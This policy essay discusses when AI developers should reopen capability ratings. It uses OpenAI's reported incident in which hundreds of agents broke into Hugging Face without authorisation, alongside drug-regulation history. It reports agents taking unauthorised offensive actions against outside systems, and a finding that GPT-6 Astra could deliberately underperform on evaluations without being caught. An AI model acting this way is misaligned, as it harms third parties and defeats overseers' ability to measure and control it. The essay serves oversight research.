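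OpenAI had some evidence before it rated Sol. According to its technical report on the incident, one team noticed unauthorised behaviour in late May. In late June, staff responding to a security alert decided they didn't need to stop the test run involved. The leaders responsible for incident response did not understand how significant the agents' actions were, and the company later accepted that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

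### Had either model reached Critical?

Critics argued within days of the disclosure that the model had met the Critical threshold. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, Nolan (2026) quotes Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, as saying it "looks awfully like this internally deployed model met the critical criteria". The founder of the Midas Project agreed, based on "a plain reading" of the framework. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the incident didn't count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain much better how the threshold worked. OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about the rating and said it was conducting a thorough review.

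A model can qualify as Critical for cybersecurity in two ways under OpenAI's framework. The first requires working attacks on unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many hardened critical systems. The critics' case is weak on this criterion because the July incident involved only a few organisations, and the Midas Project's founder acknowledged that the flaws might not have been severe enough to qualify.

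Their case is stronger for the second route, a new kind of attack on hardened targets by a model given only a general goal. OpenAI concluded in its own technical report that the incident showed agents working together can "successfully attack hardened production environments", which is close to the wording of the threshold. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so they had even less direction than the threshold allows. OpenAI could still argue that the strategy wasn't new enough, or that "hardened" means something stricter in the framework than in the technical report.

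Most of this evidence concerns the internal model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the main break-in to that model. Sol's agents had a smaller part. They repeated an attack that another agent had already worked out, and they copied some private data. Repeating an attack takes much less ability than inventing one, so the incident is fairly weak evidence that Sol was Critical. Calvin's comment was also about the internal model, although people could easily take it as a claim about the released one.

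The number of agents makes the evidence harder to interpret. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, found that about 700 agents took part in the attack, according to Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI thinks the agents could do far more by pooling their work than any one of them could alone. It had also let some of them use far more reasoning than customers can buy. The Critical threshold describes what "a model" can do, and it is unclear whether that includes hundreds of copies sharing discoveries. But users can build scaffolding that runs many copies at once, so a rating that covers only one copy would miss one of the ways people use models.

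OpenAI's main reassurance was that, when it tested the safeguards on customers' versions of its models at the time, it concluded they would have prevented the incident. This is a good reason to think Sol was safer as sold than in the test. But it doesn't affect whether Sol was High or Critical, because those levels depend only on capability.

### What OpenAI's review concluded

OpenAI promised on July 28 that after its investigation it would review the matter with its Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee under the Preparedness Framework. If those bodies reconsidered Sol's rating, this was the first known reopening of a released model's rating. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a conclusion. The technical report, published on August 26, includes a plan of action covering security, monitoring, alignment and incident response, but it has no section on the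 models' ratings.

OpenAI had asked two outside investigators, METR and Redwood, to assess the models' behaviour between July 7 and 13. It did not ask them to judge whether the Critical threshold had been met. Their assessment would help explain why the agents acted as they did, but judging the threshold would also have required evidence from outside that week, including Sol's test results.

OpenAI did rate a new version of Sol while the investigation was under way. *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card dated August 6, covers an updated Sol for ChatGPT. The July version remained in use in some of OpenAI's other products. OpenAI placed the update below Critical because its measured abilities were similar to those of the July version, "which are also below Critical". So if the July rating was wrong, the August rating probably was too.

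The tests behind that comparison could not have revealed much. The new version scored about 97% on OpenAI's internal hacking challenges, almost the same as the July version, so neither had much room left to improve. It also passed 10 of 12 simulated attack scenarios, compared with 12 of 13 for GPT-5.5. That result gives no sign of a large gain in ability. But the system card reports no result for the updated Sol on the test OpenAI had used in July to rule out Critical, and its cybersecurity section doesn't mention Hugging Face.

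On September 1, OpenAI called Astra the first model it was designating as Critical. This implies that by then it had not moved Sol to Critical or given the internal model that rating.

OpenAI nevertheless did much of what a Critical rating would have required. It stopped all training and use of the internal model by July 25 and paused some training of other models for two weeks. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had never before paused any AI development because of safety concerns. A formal rating for the internal model would have changed little once its training and use had stopped. A formal rating would have mattered more for Sol, because customers were still using it with safeguards designed for a High model.

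### What moved Astra's rating

A few days of internal test results and some expert assessments led OpenAI to announce on August 7 that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements, and planned to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model too.

Over the next three weeks, OpenAI gathered evidence that Astra lacked the weakness that had kept Sol below Critical. Sol had found promising flaws in hardened software but couldn't turn them into complete attacks. Astra was able to do this in the expert-led tests of a hardened browser and operating system. These tests were closer to the threshold's wording than the benchmark on which Astra had a perfect score.

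OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. It restarted one large training run on August 28, four days before it announced the rating. When it released Astra on September 3, it extended its monitoring for unauthorised actions to all customers' use of the model with tools.

Irregular also compared Astra with Sol. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives results for FrontierCyber, a set of challenges involving unknown flaws in real products that Irregular had used to test Sol in July.

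| FrontierCyber difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol, July system card | GPT-5.6 Sol, comparison with Astra | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Easy | 11% | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 12% | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 5% | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Astra did much better than Sol but solved none of the elite challenges. A developer using this test alone would have had to decide whether a model that failed every elite challenge could be rated Critical.

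Sol's own success rate on hard challenges also more than tripled between the two rounds. Someone may have found a better way to use the model, but a change in the challenges or the testing software is at least as likely. Chance may also explain part of the increase, since the July round had only 67 hard challenges. In the second round Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, which suggests that the difficulty labels or the small samples are unreliable. On another Irregular test, which requires a model to carry out a whole attack, Sol's average went from 28% to 27%. Anyone who wanted to reopen Sol's rating because of these figures would first have to rerun both rounds under the same conditions.

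OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra can control its written reasoning better than Sol can. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being caught. OpenAI found no general tendency to do this in normal use, but the ability would make a low score on a future test weaker evidence for moving Astra down a level.

People have also found new uses for Astra since its release, starting with OpenAI. On September 29, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra, to the system card. A change like this could be a reason to reopen a High rating. But Astra was already at the top level for cybersecurity, so a review could only have lowered its cyber rating or left it unchanged.

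### The December cyber range

On December 1, three months after Astra's release, AISI published the most useful evidence yet about an existing rating. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on a cyber range, a simulated network that models try to break into. Zero Energy is the hardest range AISI has built, with stronger security than its earlier ranges and no way in planted by the designers.

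GPT-6.2 Astra, the version OpenAI released in November, compromised the network in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in 11, and an unrelated fault stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Sol failed in every run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

The results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models, particularly by the second route, because the models had to find their way through a hardened network without human help. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

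The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, that no security team was watching the network, and that a setup error gave the model its initial access. The missing safeguards don't weaken the support for a capability rating, but the other two points do, because a security team might have stopped the intrusion and a real attacker would have had to gain that access.

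AISI used Sol as a comparison, which gave a released model the kind of retest that a review of its rating would need. Sol's failures support OpenAI's decision to keep it below Critical. They are stronger evidence because the network had no active defenders, and stronger still if Sol had the same head start.

They can't rule out an occasional success, however. If Sol had 12 attempts, as GPT-6.2 Astra did, its true success rate could be as high as about 22%, because a model with that rate would still fail 12 times in a row about 5% of the time:

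(1 − 0.22)^12 ≈ 5%

An attacker who could keep trying might accept odds well below that. The result also does not show what hundreds of Sol agents could do by sharing their discoveries. It makes the critics' case against Sol weaker than it was in July, but it does not cover the internal model, which AISI did not test on the range.

If both Astra models had failed, that alone would not have justified lowering their ratings, because a model can fail on one network and still be able to break into many others. A single success on a test this hard is therefore better evidence of whether a model meets a threshold than a single failure is.

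### Claude Opus 4 and rating high under doubt

Anthropic faced a similar doubt in May 2025 and dealt with it differently. Its earlier models were clearly below the threshold for helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but Anthropic couldn't show this for Claude Opus 4. In one Anthropic trial, people who used Opus 4 to draw up plans for acquiring biological weapons scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those who had only the internet. The result was worrying but didn't settle whether the model had crossed the threshold.

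Anthropic released Opus 4 before settling its rating but still applied its ASL-3 safeguards, including filters that block dangerous answers and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights. OpenAI, by contrast, had settled Astra's rating before release.

This approach makes some later reviews unnecessary. Suppose a developer believes that giving a dangerous model too little protection would cost 20 times as much as giving a harmless model too much. It should then use the stronger safeguards whenever the chance that the model is dangerous is above

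1 / (1 + 20) ≈ 5%

If the chance is 30% at release, the developer applies the safeguards. New evidence that raises it to 60% or lowers it to 15% doesn't change what the developer should do, so there is little need for a formal review. Only evidence strong enough to bring the chance below 5% would be a reason to remove the safeguards. A developer that had released the same model with weaker safeguards would have needed to act on much less evidence.

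The benefit applies only to the threshold in doubt. Anthropic had ruled out the need for the next level of protection, ASL-4, for Opus 4, and new evidence could have cast doubt on that judgement. Similarly, OpenAI had already given Sol the safeguards for a High model, but the critics thought it might be Critical. Treating every doubtful model as one level higher would protect against small rating mistakes, but a large jump in what users could do might still take the model past the next threshold.

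Precautionary safeguards can also make it harder to learn whether they were necessary, because good safeguards leave few cases of misuse to study. The developer therefore has to test the model without them. It may have less reason to do so once its testers have a newer model to test, even if customers still face unnecessary refusals on the old one.

Drug regulators have more experience removing precautions. When the FDA put a boxed warning on varenicline, it also required a large trial, but removing the warning still took almost seven and a half years. Anthropic set no date for deciding whether to relax Opus 4's safeguards, and it doesn't appear to have announced whether the model needed them.

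## What should trigger a reopening, and who should decide?

A developer that suspects a released model is more dangerous than its rating can test the model again the same day. Drug regulators can't retest a drug that quickly. The varenicline trial needed more than 8,000 smokers, and its results came years after the boxed warning. Ethical concerns stopped the trial comparing rosiglitazone with Actos before it could produce a conclusive result. Running a model on 260 hacking tasks harms nobody, and the computing would cost about $2,600 for one attempt at each task, based on the roughly $10 per attempt that AISI paid.

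AI developers can reasonably check weaker signals than drug regulators can, because a developer can usually get better evidence within days. A drug regulator often has to choose between acting on poor evidence and waiting years for something better. But a good test of a model's biological ability may need human volunteers or laboratory work, and a retest can mislead if the model deliberately does badly.

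Waiting for reports of harm is also more dangerous with AI than with drugs. If a drug would eventually injure 10,000 people and regulators withdraw it after the first 100 injuries, they prevent 99% of the harm. But if someone uses a model to start an epidemic, the first confirmed report may come too late to prevent most of it. Offenders also look for the most harmful thing a model can do and try not to get caught, whereas patients don't plan or hide their side effects. And when one offender publishes a jailbreak, all the others can use it immediately, while one patient's bad reaction doesn't make the next patient's more likely.

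### Models that nobody can recall

Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out what a developer can do when a released model turns out to be dangerous. It excludes open models because the restrictions it discusses are "largely unenforceable" once anyone can run a copy. Anderljung and colleagues recommend that developers keep the legal and technical ability to withdraw a model quickly, for example by not publishing its weights until doing so seems safe enough.

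The developer of an open model therefore has to do most of the work of a later review before it publishes the weights. It has to estimate how much more capability users will learn to get out of them, and leave a safety margin for that. A later review can still warn defenders and inform the decision about the next model.

One company's open model can also affect another company's closed one. In a hypothetical scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, people use a leaked model to write prompts that get past the filters on a stronger model, and the stronger model's developer has to withdraw it. A developer that watches only its own models would miss this kind of signal.

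### When is a review worth its cost?

A developer should reopen a rating if the harm it can expect to avoid is greater than the cost of the review. Let p be the chance that the rating is too low, and d the chance that a review would discover this. Let H be the harm the developer could still prevent if it knew, and C the cost of the review. The expected benefit is p × d × H, so the review is worth doing when

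p > C / (H × d)

Suppose a review costs $200,000, the avoidable harm is $20 million and the review has a 70% chance of finding an error. These figures are invented, as are the others in this calculation and the next. The threshold is

200,000 / (20,000,000 × 0.7) ≈ 1.4%

The developer should reopen the rating even if it is 98% sure that the rating is right.

The $20 million is an expected loss, so it could represent a one-in-a-thousand chance that the wrong rating leads to a $20 billion disaster that better safeguards would have prevented. H includes only harm that the developer can still avoid, so it is smaller for a model the developer will retire next month and close to zero for weights that thousands of people have already copied.

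Besides staff and computing, C includes any losses from delaying a product, restricting customers during the review, or raising a rating that was correct. If these losses brought C to $2 million, the threshold would rise to about 14%.

### A quick retest before the full review

The developer still has to estimate p, and signals help it do that. Suppose 5% of ratings are too low. A signal, such as a jump in similar models' scores on a public test, appears for 80% of those ratings and for 10% of the correct ones. The developer follows each signal with a quick retest, which detects 90% of the ratings that are too low and gives a false alarm for 5% of the correct ones. Out of 1,000 ratings, the results would be roughly these:

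| Group | Rating too low | Rating correct | Chance that the rating is too low |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All ratings | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| No signal | 10 | 855 | 1.2% |
| Signal | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| Signal, and the retest confirms it | 36 | 5 | 88% |
| Signal, but the retest finds nothing | 4 | 90 | 4% |

About 30% of the signals are real. After the retest, that share rises to about 88%, and the number of cases needing an urgent full review falls from 135 to about 41.

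A retest can confirm a signal only if the two don't share faults. If a signal came from a public test whose answers had leaked into the training data, repeating that test would produce the same false alarm. The developer needs new tasks or a different kind of test.

A model may still need a full review after a reassuring retest. In the table, 4% of the ratings that pass the retest are still too low, which is above the 1.4% threshold for a $200,000 review. The developer should therefore review those models too, after the more urgent ones. If a full review cost $1 million, the threshold would be about 7%, and the developer could stop after a reassuring retest. The error rate for models with no signal is just below the 1.4% threshold, so the developer can leave them alone for now. If it had no way of looking for signals, the 5% chance of an error would justify reviewing all 1,000 models.

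### Extreme harms and guessed probabilities

If the avoidable harm were $10 billion, the threshold for a $200,000 review would fall to about one in 35,000. Nobody can distinguish a chance of one in 35,000 from one in 3,500, and nearly all models would qualify for a review, so the formula would no longer help the developer choose which ones to review.

The practical limit is then the number of skilled reviewers, so the developer has to decide which models to review first. It makes sense to start with the models closest to a capability threshold and the risks that would be hardest to contain. For harms this large, reviewing every relevant model on a schedule is better than arguing over whether each signal is strong enough to justify a reopening.

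The formula also gives a tiny chance of a huge disaster the same weight as a certain but much smaller loss. Many people would give up more to avoid the disaster, which is a reason to review on weaker evidence than the formula requires.

Guesswork matters less when the stakes are lower. If staff think the chance of an error is somewhere between 5% and 40%, they don't need to agree on a number, because the whole range is above 1.4%. If their range is 0.5% to 10%, a quick retest can narrow it. A bigger problem is that the people making the guesses may not want a review. A developer could dismiss almost any signal by assuming that little harm would follow. This would be harder if the developer had published its figures before the signal appeared.

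### Calendar reviews, event triggers or both

Few experts seem to object to retesting released models, but the harder question is when to do it. Anderljung and colleagues cite a survey of 51 experts in which 97% agreed that AI labs should keep evaluating their models for dangerous capabilities after release.

Anderljung and colleagues suggested repeating a lightweight version of the risk assessment regularly, for example every three months, and before each large update. Developers would learn of new techniques by watching what customers build and following published research. They would also collect incident reports, so the proposal relies on both scheduled checks and news of events. In 2006 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, also recommended a scheduled review for drugs. Psychiatric News reported that it called for a formal review of what people had learned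 about a drug's benefits and risks in its first five years on the market. Five years is far too long for AI models, which developers replace every few months.

Suppose a new scaffold makes a rating wrong on a random day. With a review every 13 weeks, the error will last six and a half weeks on average before the next review starts. An event trigger might start one within two weeks, but if the developer notices only 60% of such changes, it will never review the other 40%. With both, the average wait is a little under four weeks and the longest is 13. (The 60% and the two weeks are guesses, and the calculation assumes that every review finds the error.)

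Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) argue in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* that current safety frameworks schedule reassessments around training. If someone rebuilds the scaffold, the software around the model, between assessments but leaves the model unchanged, nobody has to examine the result. Yet a better scaffold lets the same model do more, up to a limit. For example, a coding agent could write a script that tests its changes in isolation, then use it to check later changes it couldn't have checked before.

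If they are right, an auditor should check more than whether the weights have changed. This is still a hypothesis, though. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose an experiment that would keep the model fixed and add abilities to the scaffold one at a time, but they haven't run it. The scaffold comparisons by Starace and METR support the hypothesis only partly, because some scaffolds made a large difference and others made almost none.

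Frameworks are also weak on what should happen when someone discovers a new risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Google DeepMind a score of 10% on this point. DeepMind promises to update its list of risk areas at least once a year, but doesn't explain how finding a risk after release would lead it to model that risk again. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers monitor models inconsistently after release and seldom in a standard form.

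An expiry date on each rating would help. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that reviewers ask the developer to justify how long its safety case will remain valid, and that the case explain what observed behaviour would invalidate it. The tests behind a rating can also become outdated. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a template for reporting on AI tests, includes a question about which predefined events would require people to reconsider a test, such as models reaching the maximum score or test answers leaking into training data.

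### Three possible triggers

A trigger needs a condition that outsiders can check and a deadline counted from when the information arrives. If the deadline is counted from when the developer agrees that the information is important, the developer can delay as long as it likes. The table gives one possible set of triggers. Its deadlines are guesses about how fast a well-staffed developer could work, and would need adjusting after a trial.

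| New information | Evidence that requires a quick retest | Deadline | Result that reopens the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better elicitation method | A repeatable result showing a gain that could bring the model up to the warning score, allowing for measurement error | 14 days | The model's own score is within measurement error of the warning score |
| Scaffolding advance | A gain of that size, or a working system with tools, memory or numbers of copies that the release tests didn't cover | 30 days | The same, or success at a task the rating assumed was beyond the model |
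| Misuse report | One case that identifies the model version, its tools and what it did without human help | 3 days to check the logs, 7 to try to reproduce the case | The model repeats something its rating implies it can't do, or the developer can't rule this out in time |

The earlier example of a model that scored 40% on a hacking test with a warning score of 60% shows how the elicitation trigger works. An estimate borrowed from someone else's model has an error of about 10 points either way. A 10-point gain on the other model would therefore be enough to require a retest, because the developer's model might now score anywhere from 40% to 60%. For a model that scored 20% at release, the gain would have to be 30 points. Under this rule, nobody has to decide whether a gain is "significant", and smaller gains trigger a retest for models closer to the warning score.

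The retest replaces the borrowed estimate with a direct measurement, with an error of about 6 points. A score of 54% or more would reopen the rating. The people the threshold is about must also be able to use the method.

Scaffolding gets a longer deadline because engineers may need time to get someone else's system running. The developer should measure the gain since its last full test, not since the previous scaffold. Otherwise, ten improvements of two points each could add 20 points without setting off the trigger. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues suggest also measuring how many tasks an agent can solve at least once in many tries. If that number rises while the model stays the same, the scaffold has let the agent solve tasks it couldn't solve before. When the developer releases the scaffold itself, it can retest before release, so it needs no grace period.

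Running more copies of a model is a reason to test, but it doesn't guarantee better performance. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues ran 30 coding agents built on two Claude models, which tended to fail on the same tasks. On 23 of the 55 tasks, more than half of the agents failed, so letting them vote would not have solved those tasks. These agents worked separately, whereas the agents that broke into Hugging Face shared their discoveries, which may help much more than voting.

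The misuse trigger depends on how serious a case is, and a single well-supported case is enough. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) likewise proposes a monitoring system, modelled on drug surveillance, that escalates incidents according to their severity rather than the number of reports. In O'Brien and colleagues' example for biological weapons, the developer would act on clear evidence that someone had used its model to design a dangerous new pathogen. It would also act if someone had used similar abilities to design a harmless organism. The second condition lets the developer respond before anyone has made a weapon, but it could also cover legitimate research, like some of the cases Anthropic described in 2026.

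A vague report wouldn't meet the evidence requirement, but the developer should keep it on file. If several vague reports describe the same unexpected ability, the developer might as well run a quick retest, since it takes little effort.

Once a rating is reopened, the developer could have 30 days to complete the full review. If it missed the deadline, it would have to apply the safeguards for the next higher rating until it finished the review. Without such a consequence, reviews can take years, as many of the FDA's did.

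### What to do during the review

A developer doesn't need to settle the rating before it protects people. O'Brien and colleagues list five kinds of restriction for models that customers reach through the developer's servers:

- It can block particular users, or limit access to an approved list.
- It can limit how often people use the model, for example by capping prompts per hour.
- It can restrict features, by filtering outputs, shortening the text the model can handle at once or withdrawing customers' ability to train it further.
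- It can prohibit some uses or cut off some tools.
- It can shut the model down, temporarily or for good.

The restriction should match the suspected risk. If a new method works by making thousands of attempts, a cap on attempts may be enough. If a scaffold is dangerous because it connects the model to laboratory equipment, the developer can block that connection without restricting other customers. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical cases, a company raises its cap on prompts, which makes long-running agents practical for the first time. Journalists then find people using them to destabilise a small country. The company restores the cap for everyone except approved safety-critical customers, such as emergency services. It lifts the cap several months later, after identifying the offenders and improving its tracking.

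Stronger measures need stronger evidence, because they also hurt legitimate users. Extra monitoring is mild enough to start on the first signal, as OpenAI did with Astra before it had settled the rating. Withdrawing a model could break software that a hospital or power company relies on. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers agree on fallbacks with such customers in advance, such as an older model or human staff, and include the right to impose restrictions in their contracts.

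Some decisions are too urgent to wait for a meeting. For example, a filter must automatically block instructions for making a pathogen before the user sees them. For slower problems, O'Brien and colleagues point to the cord that let any worker stop a Toyota production line. An AI company could similarly let any senior member of its safety staff impose short-term restrictions, and require the leadership to approve an extension.

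A temporary measure should have an end date too. If it can continue indefinitely, the developer has in effect raised the rating without completing a review. Before restoring normal access, the developer should check that its fix works. O'Brien and colleagues suggest the developer may also want outsiders to certify the result.

### When can a rating come down?

A long period without trouble is not enough reason to lower a rating, since good safeguards can hide the danger. Anderljung and colleagues thought a model might need no special restrictions if it was extremely unlikely to pose a severe risk "even assuming substantial post-deployment enhancements". That is also a good standard for lowering a rating. The developer would have to test the model without its safeguards, using the best current elicitation and scaffolding, and the results would have to leave a safety margin for further gains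 in capability.

Lowering a rating takes more testing than raising one, because a few failures don't show that a model can't do something. By the rule of three, which is used in drug trials, testers need about 300 attempts without a success to be 95% confident that the true success rate is below 1%. Automated hacking tests make that many attempts practical. In biology, where a single attempt may take a volunteer several weeks, testers will usually have to accept weaker evidence and a larger safety margin.

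The developer should also check that the model isn't underperforming on purpose, and ask a team that didn't run the original tests to repeat the important ones. It could then relax the safeguards in stages, starting with customers it knows, and watch for problems. If the new rating proves wrong, the developer can restore a filter, but it can't recall weights once people have downloaded them, so it should not treat a lower rating as permission to publish them.

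A change in the world could also justify a lower rating. If software companies have fixed the kind of flaw that made a model dangerous, reviewers might find that the model no longer meets a cyber threshold. This reasoning wouldn't apply to OpenAI's biology thresholds, which use a fixed 2021 baseline.

### Cost, false alarms and secrecy

Developers could object that all this would be expensive. The computing is often cheap, but a full review also needs security specialists or biologists who are busy testing the next model. A company with a dozen public models might face dozens of new methods a year. It can save effort by testing similar models as a group and starting with the one nearest a threshold. It could also retire old models that few people use, which would remove the risk and the need to review them.

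Competition is a harder problem. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a company that withdraws a model as a precaution may lose customers to less careful rivals. If triggers are voluntary, the company that follows them most strictly stands to lose the most customers. This is a reason to apply the same minimum triggers to every large developer, by law or through a common standard.

False alarms can make staff less careful, even if each one takes little work to check. In the example with 1,000 ratings, 95 of the 135 signals are false, and staff who find nothing seven times out of ten may stop looking closely. Automatic retests would help, because staff would then see only the 41 or so cases that the retest confirms, most of which are real. O'Brien and colleagues also advise sorting alarms into real incidents, harmless events such as authorised security tests, and mistakes, then adjusting the monitoring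 rules to produce fewer of the last two.

A developer can raise its threshold for reopening a classification too far. If it keeps raising the threshold until the alarms stop, it won't know whether the alarms it removed were false or real. It can check by occasionally reviewing a few models that set off no alarm.

Publishing a review could help attackers. If a developer announces that a certain scaffold brings its model close to the Critical threshold, attackers learn which scaffold to use. Even when the method is already public, official confirmation saves them from testing it. O'Brien and colleagues add that investigators sometimes want to watch intruders for a while before revealing that they have found them.

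These are good reasons to withhold methods, and sometimes to delay an announcement, but weaker reasons to keep the whole review secret. A developer could publish the general area of risk and the date it reopened the rating, publish the outcome later, and send the technical details to a regulator or outside evaluator. A public list of open reviews, like the European Medicines Agency's list of drug signals, would have shown whether OpenAI formally reconsidered the rating of GPT-5.6 Sol.

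### Should the office that approves a drug judge its safety later?

The FDA faced a long argument over who should review its past decisions. Its Office of New Drugs approved drugs and decided what to do if they later seemed unsafe. A separate Office of Drug Safety studied the harms but could only advise. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the arrangement after the withdrawal of rofecoxib. According to GAO's *Drug Safety* (2006), the approval office had 715 staff and the safety office 106. The safety office had been led by eight directors in ten years. In 2004, the approval office requested 71% of the analyses by the safety office's main surveillance division, which started only 7% itself.

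GAO found that the FDA had no established criteria for which safety action to take or when. In March 2004, for example, FDA safety staff recommended a boxed warning for Bextra, a painkiller in the same class as rofecoxib, because severe skin reactions seemed to be 8 to 13 times as common with Bextra as with similar drugs. The approval division responsible for Bextra disagreed at first, asked for another analysis, and accepted the warning about five months later. In 2005 the FDA asked the manufacturer to withdraw the drug, partly because of the skin reactions. GAO thought that clear criteria might have resolved such disagreements sooner.

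Critics blamed the structure, because scientists who questioned an approved drug were in effect challenging the people who had approved it. Senator Charles Grassley, who sponsored a bill to create a separate safety centre, told Fox News, "Nobody ever wants to admit they made a mistake." In *Postmarketing Surveillance*, a 2004 editorial in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, Fontanarosa, Rennie and DeAngelis also favoured an independent centre. California Healthline's *Drug Safety* describes an earlier proposal by Raymond Woosley and colleagues for a panel like the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents but doesn't license aircraft.

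The FDA argued that people need to know a drug's whole history to judge it. Sandra Kweder, deputy director of the Office of New Drugs, told Congress that the existing structure gave safety officers "a full understanding" of risks before and after approval, Fox News reported. Two offices would also need two sets of experts on each disease. And an office that sees only injuries might give too little weight to the patients a drug helps. This concern is serious because varenicline helped many smokers quit.

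The Institute of Medicine's *A Culture of Safety* (2007) takes a middle position. It describes polarisation between the two groups of staff and attributes part of the imbalance to deadlines. Drug companies paid fees to the FDA, and in return the agency had to meet targets for how quickly it reviewed new drugs. It had no similar targets for monitoring approved ones, so managers had a reason to put approvals first. AI companies have the same problem when they set launch dates for new models but no deadlines for reviewing released ones.

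Applied Clinical Trials reported that the Institute's committee recommended giving the two offices joint responsibility for safety decisions after approval. The committee added that a separate centre might become necessary if the reforms didn't work, according to Pink Sheet's *FDA Drug Safety Reforms Not Enough To Fix Problems, IoM Committee Says*.

The Congressional Research Service's *Drug Safety* describes bills in Congress in 2007 that would have created the separate centre, but the law passed that year did not create it. The FDA had set up an oversight board in 2005. POGO, a campaign group, complained in *A Taste of Their Own Medicine* that senior managers of the centre that approves drugs held 11 of the board's 15 seats.

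By 2009 the FDA had transferred one power to the safety office, and GAO noted that this power concerned drugs not yet on the market. GAO's *Drug Safety* (2009) recommended a timetable for transferring more powers. The FDA first agreed that a plan was desirable, but in 2012 it said a plan was no longer necessary because it had written down each office's role, set expected timelines for decisions and put the safety office in charge of coordinating reviews. GAO closed the recommendation as not implemented.

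Nobody has shown that an independent centre would have acted faster or better. GAO studied only four drugs, chosen because they had serious problems, and said its findings might not apply to others. But the record shows that advisers without authority can spend months repeating an analysis for people who are reluctant to act on it. It also shows that criteria and deadlines are part of the remedy, because they help whoever makes the decision.

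### Who should decide for AI models?

The conflict of interest is stronger at an AI company than it was at the FDA. A dangerous drug might have embarrassed the FDA staff who approved it, but they didn't earn money from its sales. At Anthropic and OpenAI, the chief executive has the main say over both releasing a model and later changing its rating, and the company earns money from the model in the meantime.

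Developers still have to do much of the work because they hold the logs, can run the model without its safeguards and can restrict access within minutes. Requiring an outside body to approve each temporary measure would only slow them down. The case against letting developers make the final judgement is that they have reasons to favour the result they hoped for. Williams and Scurrell argue that companies tend to design tests to confirm that a product is ready to launch, and that a team of technical adults will overlook failures that affect other kinds of users.

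Outside evaluators are less likely to share these blind spots, but Anderljung and colleagues say they need expertise in drawing out a model's abilities and enough access to test it under realistic conditions. They also need enough time and money, because a shallow audit can create false confidence, and their results should go to the public or a regulator. Williams and Scurrell add that evaluators must be financially independent. An evaluator that takes no money from a developer may still depend on it for access, and may hesitate to publish a finding that could keep it from being invited back. The developer also chooses the questions, as OpenAI did when it left the Critical threshold out of METR and Redwood's investigation.

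A regulator can demand access and make its decision binding, but its weaknesses are speed and knowledge. Most people who know how to test frontier models work for the companies that build them or depend on those companies for access, and Anderljung and colleagues warn that rules based on industry expertise may favour industry. The FDA had far more staff and experience than any AI regulator, and it still took years to deal with many of its safety signals.

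Starting a review requires less authority than changing a rating, so it would make sense to divide the decision. In Europe's drug system, a single reviewer can bring evidence of a possible safety problem to the safety committee. For AI models, the developer's safety team, an approved outside evaluator or the regulator could each be allowed to reopen a rating by giving written reasons. If an evaluator reopened ratings too freely, the regulator could revoke its approved status.

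Vaccine trials offer a model for the next step. O'Brien and colleagues describe how several companies paused their COVID-19 vaccine trials after a participant fell ill. The companies did not have to prove first that the vaccine was at fault, but they had to inform the regulator and an independent safety board. The board investigated and could recommend that the trial restart, stay stopped or resume slowly with more testing. Regulators then accepted the recommendation or asked for more information.

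An AI developer could follow much the same procedure. It would impose temporary measures and run the retest, and a panel of people who had no part in approving the release would recommend a rating. The panel would need its own access to the model and the logs so it didn't have to rely on the developer's summary. The developer could raise the rating immediately, but it would need the regulator's agreement to keep or lower the rating against the panel's advice.

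The European Commission already has some of the powers this would require, but California would need a new law before it could overrule a developer's rating.
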